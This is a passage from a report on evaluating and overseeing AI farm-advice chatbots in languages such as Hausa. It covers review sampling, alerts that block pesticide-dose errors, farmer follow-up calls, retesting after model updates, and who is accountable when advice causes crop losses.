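Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that runs phone advice services for farmers, has a similar three-part framework. In the model assessment, experts check a set of questions and reference answers, an LLM judge marks the chatbot's replies, and an expert re-marks some of them to test the judge. The user journey assessment starts with a quick trial in which a few farmers or extension workers look for obstacles and experts look for glaring mistakes. PxD then studies a wider range of farmers through usage data, observation, surveys and experiments with different features. The product assessment measures response time, downtime and how the software handles errors.

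Watching how people use an app can reveal problems that no accuracy test would find. For example, excellent Hausa doesn't help a farmer who can't find the language button. In one PxD app, people tapped the words for temperature, price and language instead of the buttons beside them.

Kpodo and colleagues place PxD's product assessment at the process level, but it only partly fits there. Measuring response time and downtime doesn't establish who may withdraw a dangerous answer or who pays for a lost crop. A team that adopts the framework should add a written plan for those decisions.

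PxD also calls a randomised trial or other impact evaluation "an essential final step" before delivering such a tool at scale. FarmerChat passed a million users while its trials were still running.

### Records and weekly reviews

For each question, the developer should store the farmer's recording, the transcript, any English versions, the retrieved passages, the final text and audio, and the version of each piece of software used. A bilingual reviewer can then find the step that went wrong. Because a voice can identify a person, the developer should ask farmers for permission to keep recordings and store phone numbers separately from them.

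A Hausa service might answer 2,000 questions a week and have one native-speaker reviewer who knows farming and has six hours a week for checking. At six minutes each, the reviewer can check 60 answers. Half should be a random sample, to track the overall error rate. The other half should be the answers most likely to be dangerous, such as those that involve chemicals or unfamiliar pests, got a thumbs-down, or led the caller to ask the same question again immediately.

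A weekly sample of 30 random answers is too small to measure rare harm. Ten weeks of samples add up to 300 answers, which is enough for a useful estimate only if the service stays the same. If the developer changes the model in week six, the evaluator has to start a new count.

The number of reviews should rise and fall with farmers' use of the service during the season. In a survey in Nigeria, 60 Decibels found that 29% of farmers used digital information services at planting time, and fewer than 10% later in the season. Most planting advice is of little use a month late, so if reviewers only reach the backlog after the rush, they will find mistakes too late for farmers to correct them.

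### Alerts for pesticides and doses

If a fifth of the questions are about chemicals, listening to all 400 each week would take 40 hours. Software should instead check every chemical answer against the red lines before the farmer hears it. It needs to check the final Hausa text as well as any English draft. If it finds a banned product or a dose above the label limit, it should block the answer, refer the caller to an adviser and alert an agronomist the same day.

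A month without alerts may mean that the service is safe or that the alerts have stopped working. To find out which, the team can name a banned product in a test reply every week and check that the agronomist gets the alert.

A sudden change in the topics farmers ask about should also trigger an alert. Suppose questions about insurance claims rise from 10 a week to 60 just after a speech recognition update. Farmers may have more losses to claim for, or the new software may be transcribing "pesticide" as "claim", an error Digital Green's engineers saw in Hindi. A native speaker can find out which by listening to ten of the recordings.

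### Reports from people who visit farms

Extension agents see problems that don't show up in the logs, such as scorched leaves or a field planted too early. The team should give them a number to call to report these problems, and ask them for the crop, the date, what the farmer did and, if possible, a photo and the farmer's phone number. The evaluator can use these details to find the original conversation and check whether the service recommended what the farmer did.

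An agent responsible for 1,000 farmers will miss most of the damage, so a month with few reports is weak evidence of safety. Agents who work for the service, like those who help farmers use UlangiziAI, know its users well but may hesitate to report their employer's mistakes. They should be able to report directly to the evaluator.

### Calling farmers back

The FarmerChat survey is a good model for follow-up calls. The interviewers knew what each farmer had asked but not what the chatbot had replied, so they couldn't hint at the expected answer. A Hausa-speaking interviewer might ask, "What did you do about the caterpillars in your maize?" An agronomist can then compare the farmer's account with the chatbot's reply and mark whether the reply was right. The survey did not report this last step.

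| | The farmer followed the advice | The farmer did something else |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was right | Ask how the crop did | Ask whether the wording, the cost or distrust was the reason |
| The advice was wrong | Warn the farmer and look for others who heard it | Correct the answer before someone follows it |

Cost will come up often. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) describes a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that attacks maize, but recommends a spray she can't afford. That reply would get full marks on an accuracy test.

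For most questions, two weeks is long enough for the farmer to have acted and short enough for them to remember. The team should call a small group again after harvest, including people who have stopped using the service.

Some calls to farmers are urgent, because a crop can fail as quickly as Wu's sesame, which was dying the day after he sprayed. When a reviewer confirms that an answer is dangerous, the team should block it, search the logs for everyone who received similar advice, and phone them in their own language within hours. The team then adds the question to the set it uses to test future versions.

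### Retesting after every update

Developers of services in smaller languages have good reason to change models often. Gooey.AI, the firm behind UlangiziAI's software, regularly swaps its language models and speech recognition tools because each generation handles languages such as Chichewa better, according to NVIDIA. But every swap makes the previous evaluation less relevant, and so can a change to the translation software, synthetic voice or document collection.

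After an update, the team can retest the whole service by playing 200 recorded questions through the old and new versions. Software compares the product, dose, unit and timing in each pair of replies, and a native speaker listens to the pairs that differ. Listening to 30 pairs takes about three hours. Chatbots can give different replies to the same question by chance, so the team should first run the old version twice. If 20 replies differ between those two runs, 30 differences between the old and new versions are less alarming.

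Suppose 12 of the 30 replies are better, 4 are worse and 14 differ in harmless ways. If one of the 4 worse replies contains a tenfold overdose, the team should hold the update back, even though more replies improved than got worse. An update that passes can go to 5% of callers first, with the old version ready to take over. The team should also listen to some replies that the software marks as unchanged, since a new voice may mispronounce a number that is correct in the text.

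The team can run 20 of the recorded questions every night to catch changes that a supplier doesn't announce. This costs very little, and the team will know by morning if a dose in the answers has changed.

### Who answers for errors

A farm service may have many owners. One of the five AIEP services came from a partnership of eight organisations, including research institutes, software companies and farmers' groups. If a farmer loses a crop, the cause might be an old manual, a translation model or a careless update, each from a different partner, and the farmer can't be expected to find out which. One organisation should accept complaints, decide on compensation and have the power to switch the service off. The service should give that organisation's name and phone number in the farmer's language. The partners can divide the cost of compensation by contract.

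According to a World Bank article republished by eTrade for all, in most current deployments extension agents or agronomists check answers before farmers receive them. A phone service that replies within eight seconds can't work this way, and slower services may not have enough people to check every answer. If each of an agent's 1,000 farmers asked one question a week, checking the replies at six minutes each would take 100 hours a week. An agent who approves answers without reading them doesn't prevent any errors but is still blamed for them.

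Farmers may value human checks when people have time to do them. In Ghana, Li and colleagues surveyed 36 farmers, who strongly agreed that an extension officer's approval increased their trust in the advice. The team concluded that purely automated advice lacks credibility, but it surveyed no farmers who had received advice without this approval. Almost all the Kenyan FarmerChat users trusted an automated service, so distrust will not protect farmers from unchecked answers.

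Responsibility is harder to separate when a government runs the service. Farmers downloaded MahaVISTAAR-AI, the Indian state of Maharashtra's chatbot, more than 3 million times in a few months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). The chatbot shows its sources, but a genuine source doesn't prove that the translated reply matches it. In October 2026, the Government of Lesotho's *Through New Artificial intelligence (AI)-Powered Chatbots Developed by Lesotho Government* announced that the country was developing a chatbot for farmers.

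Farmers are likely to treat a government chatbot's answers as official advice. The same government may also approve pesticides, employ extension agents and receive complaints, in which case it would be investigating itself. Before launch, the government should name the official who can suspend the service and let an outside body, such as a university or farmers' union, review a random sample of answers and publish the results.

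Responsibility for a service can also pass to a new owner. PxD's *Digital advisory service reaching 20000 northern Nigerian farmers* (2026) describes a plan to transfer its Hausa phone service to Nigeria's federal agriculture ministry, which hopes to reach millions. Anyone handing over an AI service should include the test recordings, the list of red lines and a budget for native-speaker reviewers, because the new owner can't check the service without them.

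### Imperfect advice or no adviser

Checking costs money and delays services that could already be helping farmers. Kenya's official ratio, from 2012, is one extension agent per 1,000 farmers, but Pethe puts the current ratio at about one per 5,000. In Nigeria it is one per 10,000, according to GSMA's *Ensuring food security by solving the agricultural information gap*. Pethe also notes that government agents reach only 10% of farm households in India. Many others ask a shopkeeper, who earns money from whatever they buy.

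A fair test therefore compares the service with the advice farmers get now. Suppose 1,000 farmers have a pest problem. On their own, 300 treat it correctly and 20 do something harmful. With the chatbot, 600 treat it correctly and 30 do something harmful. The service helps 300 more farmers and harms 10 more, so it is worthwhile unless each harm is more than 30 times as bad as a correct treatment is good. If farmers instead rely on shopkeepers whose advice harms 50 in 1,000, the chatbot also reduces harm.

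These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones. An evaluator could estimate them roughly by having people ask local shopkeepers, extension agents and the chatbot the same 50 questions. Agronomists would then mark all the answers without knowing where each came from.

The comparison with shopkeepers leaves out how far an error can spread. A careless shopkeeper misleads the customers of one shop, but a wrong dose in a chatbot's manual can reach every farmer who asks about that pest in the same week. Being better than the average shopkeeper is therefore too low a standard for pesticide advice, though it may be good enough for advice on spacing or compost, where mistakes do less harm and farmers can often correct them the following season.
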